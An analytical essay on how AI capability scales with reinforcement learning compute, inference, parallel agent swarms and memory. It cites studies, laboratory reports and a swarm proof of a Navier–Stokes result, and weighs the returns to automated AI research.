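Epoch AI's figures show the frontier rising by 14 ECI points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Pretraining compute doesn't explain the change. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. GPT-5 nevertheless scores the equivalent of about 13 ECI points higher in Ho and colleagues' data. According to the article, pretraining compute stopped growing for a while because OpenAI had too few chips to continue the old trend and because researchers had found more efficient ways to turn compute into performance. Reinforcement learning was one of the main ways.

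The most detailed public study of how it scales is by Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, who used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly training a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. They measured the share of unseen problems that the model solved, and fitted an S-shaped curve:

*R* = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*C*mid/*C*)^*B*)

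Here *R*₀ is the starting score, *A* is the ceiling, *C*mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and *B* sets how steep the curve is. If *B* is 1, a run that uses ten times *C*mid gets 91% of the possible gain, and a run that uses a hundred times *C*mid gets 99%, so the second tenfold increase adds only about 8 percentage points.

The ceiling depends on the training method. Doing the calculations in the model's last layer at higher numerical precision raised the estimated ceiling from 52% to 61%, which extra compute could not have achieved with the old method. Larger models also had higher ceilings. Some methods that looked better in short runs had lower ceilings, so a laboratory that runs only short tests can choose the wrong method.

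The curve predicted the results of somewhat longer runs well. For the largest run, Khatri and colleagues fitted it to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and correctly predicted the score at 100,000, which is only twice as much compute. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that an S-curve and a straight line against the logarithm of compute both fit the early part of training well. They diverge later because the S-curve flattens, and which one predicts better varies between training runs and benchmarks. We therefore can't tell from the published data what a thousandfold increase in compute would do.

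Expanding reinforcement learning has also taken little extra compute because it started small. Khatri and colleagues report that DeepSeek's R1-Zero model used 100,000 GPU-hours for reinforcement learning, or 3.75% of its pretraining compute. Raising that tenfold would add about a third to the compute for the whole training run. Raising it tenfold again would bring it to nearly four times the pretraining compute. OpenAI already increased its reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold between its o1 and o3 models. Once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of training compute, it can grow only about as fast as the total.

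The philosopher Toby Ord thinks the returns on reinforcement learning are already poor. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, he used OpenAI's published benchmark results to estimate that it typically takes 10,000 times more reinforcement learning to match the gain from letting a model use 100 times more compute when it answers. Part of the explanation may be that a model learns little from each attempt at a long task. If the only feedback is success or failure, an attempt gives at most one bit of information. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that an attempt at the hardest tasks can take a million tokens, so each operation yields roughly a millionth as much information as in pretraining. But a bit about whether a proof worked may be far more useful than a bit about the next word of a web page, so the gap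 in usefulness is probably much smaller than a millionfold.

Little is known about how reinforcement learning scales in the largest models. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) finds that the best model size and training settings follow power laws in compute, as they do in pretraining, but notes that few such studies exist. Cunningham and colleagues call these scaling laws "largely unpublished" and ask laboratories to disclose how much compute their models use after pretraining. Without those figures, outsiders can't work out how much of the recent progress came from a one-time expansion of reinforcement learning.

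### Will the returns last?

Data is the most obvious limit. Under the corrected Chinchilla formula, a thousand times more compute requires about 32 times more text. A shortage would reduce the gains only gradually at first. If useful text had run out at Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens, a model with ten times the parameters would still have gained about 85% of the benefit shown in the first step of the table. But beyond that point, more compute could not have removed more than about half of the avoidable loss, however much was added.

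Developers can also reuse data or have models generate it. In *Learning from Less* (2026), reinforcement learning that reused the same mathematics problems up to 25 times worked nearly as well as training on new ones. Models can also write new problems, and developers can keep only the correct answers when a program can check them. Genewein and colleagues think that data from models acting in simulations and in the real world may get laboratories past a data shortage fairly smoothly.

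That is less likely where checking an answer requires an expert. In Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, Peter McIntyre, whose company builds practice tasks for several leading AI laboratories, says a shortage of human experts is slowing this work. Tom Reed, a former AI governance researcher, argues that much of the skill in AI research is unwritten and that collecting it would take months or years. Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought expects AI systems to find a more efficient way of learning, since people learn from far less data. Human learning shows that this is possible, but it doesn't show how soon anyone will find the method or how much compute it will need.

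Benchmark results also suggest that gains are largest where answers are easy to check. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence that progress had sped up on three of four measures: the ECI, the time horizon and a mathematics index. All three rely heavily on programming and mathematics. The fourth measure, based on the WeirdML benchmark, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives models only five attempts to submit working code, with no outside tools, and laboratories have not focused on training for those conditions. However, the WeirdML data covered only about a year before reasoning models, so the analysis could have missed an acceleration.

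This bias towards checkable tasks partly helps self-improvement. A program can measure whether new code runs faster or a small model reaches a lower loss, so those parts of AI research suit reinforcement learning well. Decisions about which experiments are worth running are much harder to score. More training compute might therefore make a model far better at optimizing code but improve its choice of research direction much less.

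The value of extra compute may also change as algorithms improve. Estimates by Gundlach and colleagues (2025) suggest that these improvements help large training runs more than small ones, which would make extra compute worth more with today's methods than with older ones. In the Llama data, however, the newest of the three families gained the least from extra compute. Ho and colleagues could not explain this and trusted that estimate less than the other two. With only four models in each family, the difference could easily be noise.

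## What does a trained model gain from more machines to run on?

A model's parameters stop changing when training ends, so adding machines after that can only change how a laboratory runs the model. The laboratory can let the model write more reasoning before it answers, make it write faster, or run more copies at once. Longer reasoning helps most on a single hard problem, especially if a program can check the answer. Extra copies mostly get more work done in the same time. The gain from each extra machine eventually falls in all these cases, and researchers disagree about how quickly it falls for large teams of AI agents.

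### Longer thinking

A language model does about the same amount of calculation for every token, so it has to write more tokens to put more calculation into a question. In a reasoning chain, the model writes intermediate steps before its answer. Each step becomes part of the input for the next, so the model can keep partial results and correct mistakes. Older models got little from this. OpenAI researcher Noam Brown says in Web Directions' *Why Traditional Benchmarks Fail Modern AI Models* that GPT-3, from 2020, couldn't make use of extra inference compute even with a budget of $10 million.

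Repeated sampling runs the model many times on the same question and picks one of the answers. If a program can check the answers, only one attempt needs to be correct. When each attempt has an independent chance *p* of success, at least one of *n* attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is 1%, this probability is 63% for a hundred attempts and 95% for three hundred. If *p* is 0.01%, it is about 1% for a hundred attempts.

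Most tests mix easy and hard problems, so the score rises more gradually with extra attempts than it would if every problem were equally hard. Suppose the chance of success per attempt ranges from near certainty down to one in a million, with equally many problems in each tenfold range. Each tenfold increase in attempts then solves roughly another sixth of the problems, so the score rises with the logarithm of compute. Real tests usually contain some problems that the model never solves, so the score eventually levels off below 100%.

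Naam describes many real curves as roughly logarithmic over the measured range. In January 2025 DeepSeek reported that R1-Zero solved 71% of the problems in AIME, an American mathematics competition, with one attempt each, and 87% when it gave the most common of 64 answers, a gain of about 2.6 points per doubling of compute. The preview version of OpenAI's o3 went from 76% to 88% on the ARC-AGI puzzles with 172 times as much compute, or 1.6 points per doubling. In both cases, the extra compute removed about half of the remaining errors. The ARC-AGI puzzles weren't hard for people. Toby Ord told 80,000 Hours that someone would probably solve one for less than $5.

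Search uses the compute to evaluate parts of an answer. The program tries several next steps, scores the position each one leads to and continues from the best, so it can drop a bad idea early. This works very well in board games, but in open-ended work it is often unclear whether a partial solution is any good.

### Why the gains depend on checking

Without a checker, the usual method is to take a vote among the model's answers, as in DeepSeek's result. Voting works only if the right answer is the most common one. If a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, a vote over thousands of attempts is almost always wrong, which is worse than a single attempt.

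An unreliable checker causes a similar problem. Suppose it accepts every right answer and 1% of wrong ones. If one attempt in a hundred is right, about half of the accepted answers are right. If only one attempt in a thousand is right, about one in eleven accepted answers is right, and making more attempts doesn't improve that ratio. Harder problems therefore need better checkers as well as more compute. Mathematics has an excellent checker in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify every step of a proof.

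Some tasks have a score instead of a right answer, such as how fast a piece of code runs. If the scores of independent attempts follow a bell curve, the best of 10 is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 is 2.5 above, the best of 1,000 is 3.2 above, and the best of 10,000 is 3.9 above. Each tenfold increase adds less than the one before, so the best score grows more slowly than the logarithm of the number of attempts.

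### The exchange rate between training and inference

A laboratory can train a better model and run it briefly, or run a weaker one for longer. To compare the two, Cunningham and colleagues write effective AI labour, the amount of useful work an AI workforce does, as

effective labour = *K* × *C*^γ

where *K* is inference compute and *C* is capability, again defined as *e* raised to the power of the ECI. The exponent γ sets how much capability counts relative to quantity. They put it at 0.15 to 0.3, based on a 2023 study by Villalobos and Atkinson.

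By their figures, ten times the training compute adds about 15 ECI points, which multiplies *C*^γ by *e*^(15γ). That factor is 9.5 at γ = 0.15 and 90 at γ = 0.3. A laboratory would need roughly 10 to 90 times as much inference compute to get the same work out of the old model.

The gain of 15 points is probably too high, as the Llama comparison suggested, but it would probably be a mistake to put 9 points into the formula instead, which would lower the range to between 4 and 15. The values of γ seem to come from dividing a measured trade-off by the same ECI slope. Multiplying them back gives 6.5 × 0.15, or about 1, and 6.5 × 0.3, or about 2, which corresponds to one or two tenfold increases in inference for one in training. A gentler slope would then give a larger γ and leave the exchange rate unchanged. The trade-off itself is a bigger worry, because Cunningham and colleagues warn that the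 estimate is out of date and that γ combines studies with different tasks and model generations.

Jones's experiments with Hex give a cleaner measurement, though only for a board game. A player with ten times the training compute could play equally well with about a fifteenth of the search during play. In either case, more computing at run time can make up for less training only if the weaker model has some chance of success. If it never finds the idea that a proof needs, ninety times as many attempts won't help.

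Whether more training or more inference is cheaper depends on how often the laboratory will use the model. Suppose a model cost $1 billion to train and a run on one hard problem costs $5 million. Training with ten times the compute would cost another $9 billion. Enlarging the run 10 to 90 times would cost another $45 million to $445 million, so more inference is much cheaper for one problem. The bigger training run pays for itself only after roughly 20 to 200 such problems. The laboratory can also use solutions found through long inference runs to train its next model.

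A third option is to wait for the same work to become cheaper. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that the compute cost of a fixed AI workload falls by a factor of four each year, through better hardware and more efficient software. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about a quarter of a million dollars in six years, and the same budget would cover a hundred times as much inference in a little over three years.

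### Faster thinking

A model that writes ten times faster can do ten times as much reasoning before a deadline, and it finishes steps that must be done in order in a tenth of the time. It still can't do anything that it couldn't have done before with more time.

More machines can speed up a single copy of a model only to a limited extent. An operator can spread the model over more chips, so that each chip reads fewer parameters from memory for every token. But the chips must then exchange results many times per token, and eventually those exchanges take up most of the time. A thousand times as many machines would therefore speed up one copy by far less than a thousand times.

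Where it is available, higher speed shortens the work that has to happen in sequence, which extra copies can't do. If a tenth of a project is sequential, Amdahl's law caps the gain from extra copies at tenfold. But if a thousand copies each work ten times faster as well, they finish the project 99 times as fast as one copy at the original speed.

Much of AI research, however, consists of running experiments rather than thinking. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, the economist Trammell (2026) points out that some of the calculations in training runs and experiments can't start until earlier ones finish. More chips allow more experiments to run at once, but only technical advances such as faster chips shorten each one. An agent that thinks ten times faster waits just as long for its results. If waiting takes up half of a project's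 time, even infinitely fast thinking can only double the pace.

### How many copies could a laboratory run?

The chips that trained a model can run many copies of it. Training takes about 6*ND* operations for a model with *N* parameters and *D* training tokens, and generating one token takes about 2*N*. The number of parameters cancels out, so the training cluster could ideally generate 3*D* tokens in the time that training took. For 15 trillion training tokens, roughly what Meta used for Llama 3, that is 45 trillion. If training took 100 days, the cluster could generate 5.2 million tokens a second, enough for about 100,000 copies at 50 tokens a second each.

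In practice the number of copies is lower. Chips use less of their arithmetic capacity when generating text than during training, because they spend much of the time reading from memory. Agents also have to read documents, code and tool output, which takes compute, and long inputs add calculations that the 2*N* estimate leaves out. Customers, experiments and the next training run also need the same chips. If generation were a fifth as efficient as training and the laboratory gave its agents a quarter of the cluster, it could run about 5,000 copies.

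Even 5,000 agents working day and night are a large research staff. Eth and Davidson argue in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that soon after AI can do all AI research, a laboratory could run orders of magnitude more AI researchers than there are leading human researchers. The number would then keep growing. Genewein and colleagues calculate that if effective compute grew tenfold a year for a decade, whoever runs one AI today could then run ten billion of the same quality, more than one for every living person.

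### Why copies add less than their number

Work that splits into separate pieces is the easiest to share among copies of a model. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI unleashed thousands of AI agents to study a Parkinson-like disease* describes an analysis of data from millions of mouse brain cells, in which each agent studied the effects of disrupting one gene. The agents finished in 32 minutes and cited more than 700 scientific references, while a single agent with the same workload cited 11. Human experts who didn't know which system had written which report preferred the team's report 75% of the time.

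Most research is harder to split up. Trammell gives the example of a robot factory whose owner wants to double its productivity. No number of today's engineers could do it in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably over several rounds.

Copies can also duplicate each other's work. A factory with twice the workers and materials can make twice as many goods, but two research teams that discover the same algorithm have found only one. Identical copies are especially prone to this because they tend to have the same ideas.

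Copies of a model also tend to make the same mistakes. If the errors of any two copies have a correlation of 0.1, the average of *n* estimates is only as accurate as the average of *n*/(1 + 0.1(*n* − 1)) independent ones, which stays below ten however many copies there are. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than an Einstein and a Bohr. *How Many AI Agents Are Too Many?*, in destinationCRM, reports that researchers at NTT Research and Harvard got better results from teams of models with complementary strengths than from teams of copies of a single model.

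The same research shows how coordination can fail. According to Mreža's *Može li biti previše AI agenata?*, each agent saw part of a national flag, and the group had to agree on the country. Groups of sixteen did best. Smaller groups had too little evidence, while larger ones split into camps whose members kept confirming each other's guesses. The best group size found here probably doesn't generalize to other tasks.

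*AgentWorld* (2026) tested teams of agents on long tasks such as construction and trading, and found that less than a third of their actions contributed to success even with the best model. But this average counts failed tasks as zero, and the best model failed about half of the main tasks, so its share on the tasks it completed must have been much higher. In the tasks it failed, GPT-5 Mini spent 26% of its actions on chatting. Large software projects are also difficult. Lin, in *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, reports that a swarm built by the coding company Cursor produced a web browser from scratch, but it fell far short of polished software.

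AI copies have some advantages over human colleagues. They start with the same knowledge and can share code and experiment records without years of training. Trammell expects this to make research much easier to divide when machines take over from people, though he thinks the gain will be one-off. Developers could also train copies to think differently from one another.

### When do teams beat a single agent?

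Many comparisons give a team of agents more compute than a single agent, so it is hard to tell whether teamwork or the extra compute made the difference. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* cites a test in which Anthropic's multi-agent research system beat a single Claude Opus 4 by 90.2%, but the team also used many more tokens.

Teams of agents often lose their advantage over a single agent when both use equal compute. According to The Decoder's *New Stanford study reveals when teaming up AI agents is worth the compute*, researchers compared a single agent with five kinds of team on two tests of multi-step reasoning, using four models. The single agent was almost always as good or better. The researchers attribute this to information that can be lost at every handover between agents. Teams did better when the researchers badly corrupted the input text, and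 weaker models gained more from teamwork.

*PACE* (2026) breaks down one such comparison, by Tran and Kiela, according to how many tokens the models could use for thinking. Debating teams led single agents by 7.7 points at 100 tokens, a limit that cut off the reasoning of both. The two were about level at 500 tokens, and single agents led by 2.3 to 3.5 points at 1,000 to 10,000 tokens.

A simulation of household chores gave a similar result. *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) found that a three-role team completed two more of 134 tasks than a single agent with the same number of model calls, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In a second comparison, the team tied with the single agent despite having two to three times the compute.

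These tasks are short enough for one agent to keep track of everything. Teams look better on long tasks where a program can score the result. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 100 copies of a 27-billion-parameter model on 12 such tasks, including writing fast code for accelerators, proving theorems and exploiting security flaws. They compared the best result from 100 agents working alone with the best from ten teams of ten. The teams did better on 10 of the 12 tasks. The researchers also ran one team of 100 on four of the tasks, and the ten small teams beat it on all four.

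Small teams can beat both lone agents and one large team when only the best attempt counts. Suppose 100 agents work alone, in ten teams of ten, or as one team, and scores have the same spread in each case. Working alone, they make 100 attempts, the best of which lies 2.5 standard deviations above a lone agent's average. Ten teams make ten attempts, the best of which lies 1.5 standard deviations above a team's average. The teams therefore win if cooperation raises the average by more than one standard deviation. One team of 100 makes a single attempt, so to match the ten teams it would need an average 1.5 standard deviations above theirs.

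Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 5.5 also favour fairly small teams of agents. According to Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next "scaling law"*, the biggest improvement came from going from one agent to ten. Using a hundred agents mostly added speed. They did far better than 10 or 30 within two hours, but the smaller teams caught up when they had more time.

OpenAI tells developers that teams of agents bring "higher intelligence" as well as speed. The best evidence for this may be a study from Microsoft Research and Berkeley, described in Understanding AI. On some benchmarks, teams scored higher than single agents that had plenty of time and resources, and only a team could finish one of the tasks. Teams helped most on long tasks where agents could check their progress. AI research has many tasks like that, but the study covered only a few examples.

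### The Navier–Stokes run

The best-known swarm solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid motion can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that on 1 September 2026 the company set groups of agents to work on all the open Millennium Prize problems, using a model it had not released. Some of the Navier–Stokes groups tried to prove that fluid motion always stays smooth, and others tried to prove that it can break down.

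Nearly 100 agents first solved the Euler problem, a related problem about fluids without viscosity, in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler result. Staff used Codex, the company's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others. A group of around 10,000 agents proved that an initially smooth fluid, driven by a smooth force, can reach unlimited speed in finite time. They found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started. Writing and checking it in Lean took another 17 hours.

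The Navier–Stokes work used about 130 billion output tokens and 2.7 million messages. If 10,000 agents ran throughout, each wrote an average of about 13 million tokens, or 41 a second, and sent about three messages an hour. One agent at that speed would need about a century to write as many tokens. The idealized training cluster described above could generate them in about seven hours.

Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI put the cost at several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. The programmer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens used across all the problems would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At the same price, Navier–Stokes alone would cost $6.5 million.

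The run shows that a swarm can do first-rate mathematics in days, but it gives little evidence of how much each extra agent added. OpenAI didn't repeat it with fewer agents. Brown said that 1,000 agents might have done nearly as well, and he gave most of the credit to the underlying model and less than 10% to multi-agent work. OpenAI also switched to a further-trained version of the model partway through, and the proof built on a strategy that the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed over several years.

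Understanding AI suggests Brown may have meant that one copy would eventually have reached the same result. Perhaps it would, since many of the 10,000 agents presumably followed dead ends. But if one copy had needed even a tenth of the tokens, it would have taken ten years, and at that scale the distinction between speed and capability has little practical importance.

### How strong are the returns to more agents?

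In October 2026 Naam argued that adding agents brings logarithmic or even weaker returns on hard problems. He doubted that even a billion copies of today's models would keep making the conceptual breakthroughs that he expects self-improvement to need. In his Interconnects essay *Lossy self-improvement*, Nathan Lambert similarly argues that putting more compute and agents on one problem brings more loss and repetition.

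Researchers who model automated AI research assume much stronger returns. In Eth and Davidson's illustrative model, as Naam summarizes it, twice as many researchers produce twice as many papers. In a 2026 paper, Alan Chan and colleagues, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, assume that doubling research labour makes software improve about 2.6 times as fast, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find.

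Ord's estimate lies in between. Economists often treat research output as proportional to the number of researchers raised to a power λ, where λ = 1 means that doubling the researchers doubles the output. Ord put λ at 0.5 to 0.7 for swarms of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, about the same as estimates for human teams. The table compares these assumptions with a logarithmic curve that starts with the same gain as λ = 0.6.

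| Assumption | Output with twice the researchers | Output with 1,000 times the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | 2.6 times | About 14,000 times |
| Eth and Davidson | 2 times | 1,000 times |
| Ord, λ of 0.5 to 0.7 | 1.4 to 1.6 times | 32 to 126 times |
| Logarithmic | 1.5 times | 6 times |

Experiments with a handful of agents can't show whether output follows a power law or a logarithmic curve, because the two are too close at that scale. With four agents, a power law with λ = 0.6 gives 2.3 times the output of one agent, and the logarithmic curve gives 2.0 times. With 1,000 agents, the power law gives 63 times and the logarithmic curve gives 6 times.

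Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. Naam looks mainly at how well a group does on a given hard problem, and a score with a maximum has to flatten as it nears that maximum. Eth and Davidson look at how fast a laboratory finds improvements of all kinds. A laboratory has many things to improve at once, from data to the code that runs on its chips, and Naam accepts that output can grow in proportion to the number of agents when the jobs are independent. More agents could therefore help only a little with a single proof and still speed up a laboratory's work a fair amount.

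Naam does have one figure from a real laboratory. At OpenAI, token use per researcher rose 124-fold while the number of experiments each researcher ran rose only 1.6-fold. This implies an elasticity of about 0.1, far below the 1 that proportional returns would give. The figure probably understates what the agents added, since experiments also need chips and some of the tokens may have gone into designing better experiments or into other work.

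Eth and Davidson test their model by comparing past growth in software efficiency with past growth in the number of human researchers. This record already includes losses from duplicated work. Trammell objects that it can't show what would happen if the number of researchers suddenly grew a thousandfold. He argues that existing tools can coordinate only a limited number of researchers at any moment, and that extra researchers add nothing until the tools improve. Whether AI progress could keep accelerating on fixed hardware would depend partly on how fast that limit rises.

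No experiment so far supports returns as strong as Chan and colleagues assume, at least from adding copies of the same model. The logarithmic view relies heavily on tasks with one solution or a capped score, so Ord's range is probably a better guess for a laboratory that does a mix of work. The returns could also change. Brown says that OpenAI now trains some models alongside other agents, with tools for messaging them, whereas earlier reasoning models learned to work alone and messages distracted them. He doesn't expect swarms to make AI research a hundred times faster soon, but he hasn't ruled out a threefold speedup.

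Trammell proposes a direct test in which researchers give larger and larger groups of agents a well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measure how far each group gets in a fixed time. They could then see at what size extra agents start to duplicate work, and whether better coordination tools raise that size.

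## What do more memory and storage add?

Every copy of a model needs memory to run, and extra memory can also make each copy more capable. An AI keeps information in four places. Its weights hold what it learned in training. Its context, or working memory, holds the text of the current task, including the reasoning it has written. An external store holds documents it can search. Its notes are files that it writes and reads later, perhaps in a different task. More room for context, documents and notes mostly helps an AI find facts and keep track of long jobs. More weights can also improve its reasoning, even if the calculation per token stays the same.

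### What the weights can hold

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented biographies of up to 20 million people, with random birth dates, universities and employers, and trained models on sentences that stated these facts. Because the facts were random, they could calculate how many bits were needed to record them, and then use a model's accuracy to work out the minimum number of bits it must have stored. After enough training, models of many sizes reached about 2 bits per parameter by this measure.

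In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) used random strings instead. They drew each token from a list of 2,048, so it carried 11 bits. A model that has memorized a string gives the string's tokens a high probability, and a compression program can use those probabilities to write the string in fewer bits. The number of bits saved across the dataset measures how much the model has stored. As the dataset grew, this number levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

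The results differ mainly because the tasks differ. Each random string is repeated exactly, and every bit the model stores counts towards the total. The biographies were written in varied sentences, so the models also had to learn the wording and connect each fact to a name, but only the facts counted. In a third test, from *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026), models memorized random labels and stored only about 0.8 bits per parameter.

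A model with 70 billion parameters, whose weights fill 140 gigabytes, could therefore hold about 140 billion bits of facts (17.5 gigabytes), or 252 billion bits of random strings (31.5 gigabytes). The higher figure is a long extrapolation, since Morris and colleagues measured capacity in models with at most 20 million parameters.

Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and English textbooks together contain fewer than 14 billion bits of facts, a tenth of what this model could hold. That capacity is far too small for the training text itself. Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters, and by the corrected loss formula its training text carried about 2.8 bits per token that the model could not predict. Over 1.4 trillion tokens that comes to 4 trillion bits, about 16 times what the weights could hold even at the higher rate. Morris and colleagues found that models trained on ordinary text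 memorize it until they run out of room, and then start to learn patterns that also apply to new text.

Using more bits for each parameter adds little capacity. When Morris and colleagues went from 16 to 32 bits, capacity rose only from 3.5 to 3.8 bits per parameter. Allen-Zhu and Li could cut each parameter to 8 bits without losing any facts, but at 4 bits capacity fell to 0.7 bits per parameter.

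Storing facts in the weights also takes compute. The 2-bit figure requires about 1,000 exposures to each fact during training, and it falls to 1 bit with 100 exposures. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed in seven parts of useless text for each useful part, a model trained with 100 exposures to each fact stored one-twentieth as much. Labeling the useful text, as a web address might, reduced the loss to a factor of two. A bigger model will therefore not learn rare facts well unless it also gets more training or better-organized data.

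### How much memory a context takes

For each token in its context, a model stores keys and values, lists of numbers that it uses to find and combine relevant earlier text. The memory per token is

2 × layers × sets of keys and values per layer × numbers in each × bytes per number

A conventional 70-billion-parameter model might have 80 layers, with 8 sets of keys and values per layer. If each key and each value contains 128 numbers, at 2 bytes per number, the model needs 328 kilobytes of memory per token. Newer designs need far less. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model that needs 890 bytes per token, 437 times less than DeepSeek's first generation, mainly because many layers share the same keys and values and each number takes only about four bits.

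| | Conventional design | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| One copy, 100,000 tokens | 33 GB | 89 MB |
| One copy, 1 million tokens | 328 GB | 0.89 GB |
| 5,000 copies, 100,000 tokens each | 164 TB | 445 GB |

With the conventional design, the contexts of 5,000 copies would fill the memory of about 2,000 H100s. DeepSeek's design, which is a software improvement, would fit them on six, not counting the weights and a small cache for the most recent text.

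Long contexts also take more calculation. In the traditional design, a model compares each token with all earlier ones, so the number of comparisons grows roughly with the square of the context's length. Epoch AI found that processing time also grew roughly with the square of the length for the GPT models it tested, but almost in proportion to length for Claude models.

### How well models use a long context

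Models have become much better at finding things in long texts. *Claude Opus 4.6 targets research workflows with 1M-token context window* (Buntz, 2026) reports results on a test that hides eight items in a million tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 18.5%, and Opus 4.6, released a few months later, scored 76%. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 77% at 128,000 tokens but only 26% at a million.

*LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 models on two skills that are harder than finding an item. One was tracking something that changes, such as which cup hides a ball after many swaps. The other was learning a pattern from many examples, such as a chess player's style. As inputs grew from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, scores for finding facts stayed roughly level, while scores on the harder skills fell by as much as 80%. At 512,000 tokens, even leading models often did no better than simple guessing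 strategies on several of the tracking tasks.

The tracking results probably understate what real agents can do. Yen and colleagues told the models not to rely on code, and an agent that could write a short program would find the ball easily. The pattern results are more worrying for self-improvement. More examples should make a pattern easier to learn, and some models improved at moderate lengths, but most got worse as the context grew longer. An AI that keeps records of all its experiments in context may therefore learn no more from a thousand of them than from a hundred.

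Newer models still have trouble combining scattered information. The best model on Artificial Analysis' *MLCR-AA*, a test of reasoning over long medical records, is Claude Fable 5.2, which passes 43.9% of cases. Training a model for long contexts can also make it worse at other things. In *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026), long-context versions of two older model families did significantly worse than their short-context versions in 20 of 23 comparisons.

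### Searching a store and keeping notes

Adding text to an external store takes much less compute than training a model on it. Preparing text for search with a 100-million-parameter model, for example, takes about 200 times less compute per token than training a 7-billion-parameter model. *Scaling Retrieval-Based Language Models with a Trillion-Token Datastore* (2024) tested models that could search 1.4 trillion tokens of web pages and specialist texts. On tasks that depend heavily on knowledge, a small model with the store could beat larger models without one. Because of the saving in compute, models with a store also did better than models without one at the same training compute. At four bytes per token, the text takes up less than 6 terabytes, which fits on a few flash drives.

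Storage can also replace much of a long context. Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026), in *You don't need long context*, put long documents in files and let Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol read them piece by piece. This changed accuracy by −0.4 to +40 points compared with putting the whole input in the context. Some of the largest gains probably came from inputs too long for the model, since Opus 4.5 accepts only 200,000 tokens and some tests ran to a million.

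For long tasks, Belcak and colleagues had the models write a summary whenever the context reached a limit, then start again with only the task and the summary. With limits of 8,000 to 48,000 tokens, the models' accuracy stayed within 6 points of their accuracy with the full history, in either direction. When the models started again after every action, GPT-5.6 Sol lost 2 to 3 points on two coding benchmarks and Opus 4.5 lost none.

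These tasks were not very long, though. When the models kept their full history, the median run on the coding benchmarks peaked at only 17,000 to 32,000 tokens. *EdgeBench* (2026) used runs of up to 12 hours and compared Claude Opus 4.8 with context windows of 1 million and 200,000 tokens. Both versions could keep files and notes. The longer context raised the score by 5.8 points after two hours and 4.4 after twelve, so notes replace much of a long context but not quite all of it.

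The notes take up little space. Exabase (2026), which sells memory systems for agents, equates 10 million tokens with a year of daily conversations with an agent. That is about 40 megabytes of text, so one drive could hold a year of notes from 5,000 agents. Finding the right note is harder than storing it. On a test of memory across conversations, Exabase's system scored 76.9% with 100,000 tokens of history and 68.0% with 10 million. A rival system fell from 63.0% to 40.6%.

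Storage can also save compute directly by keeping the results of calculations. After its models process text, DeepSeek keeps the text's keys and values on flash drives or in server memory for at least 72 hours. For DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the keys and values of 100,000 tokens take up 89 megabytes, and reusing them saves at least 1.6 × 10^15 operations, nearly two seconds of work for an H100 at full speed. This helps only when a model has to read the same text again, which agents do constantly with their own history.

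### Why memory speed limits a single copy

A chip has to read the weights again for each step, which normally produces one token. A copy's maximum speed in steps per second is therefore the memory bandwidth divided by the size of the weights it uses. If a model uses 100 gigabytes of weights and the chip reads 8 terabytes per second, it can take at most 80 steps per second. Operators can get more tokens per step by having a small, fast model predict several tokens ahead, which the large model then checks in one step.

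Many models now use a mixture-of-experts design, which divides the weights into blocks and uses only a few blocks for each token. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has 552 billion weights in its main network but uses 16 billion of them to write a token. At one byte per weight, it needs 552 gigabytes of memory but reads 16 gigabytes per step, so the same 8 terabytes per second would allow 500 steps per second. This design only modestly reduces the knowledge a model can store. Allen-Zhu and Li tested a mixture-of-experts model that used 8.8% of its weights at a time, and its capacity for facts was about 77% of an ordinary model's.

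Contexts also take up bandwidth, because copies that share one reading of the weights still have their own keys and values. In the conventional design above, 32 copies with 100,000 tokens each together have about a terabyte of keys and values, and the chips must read all of that, plus 140 gigabytes of weights, at every step. Belcak and colleagues measured this effect on three open models and found that generating a token cost 3.6 to 7 times as much with contexts of up to 256,000 tokens as with contexts capped at 16,000.

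Spreading one copy of the model over several chips combines their bandwidth, but the chips must exchange results, typically twice per layer, or 160 times per token in a model with 80 layers. The table shows the steps per second for the model with 100 gigabytes of weights, assuming each exchange takes either 1 or 10 microseconds.

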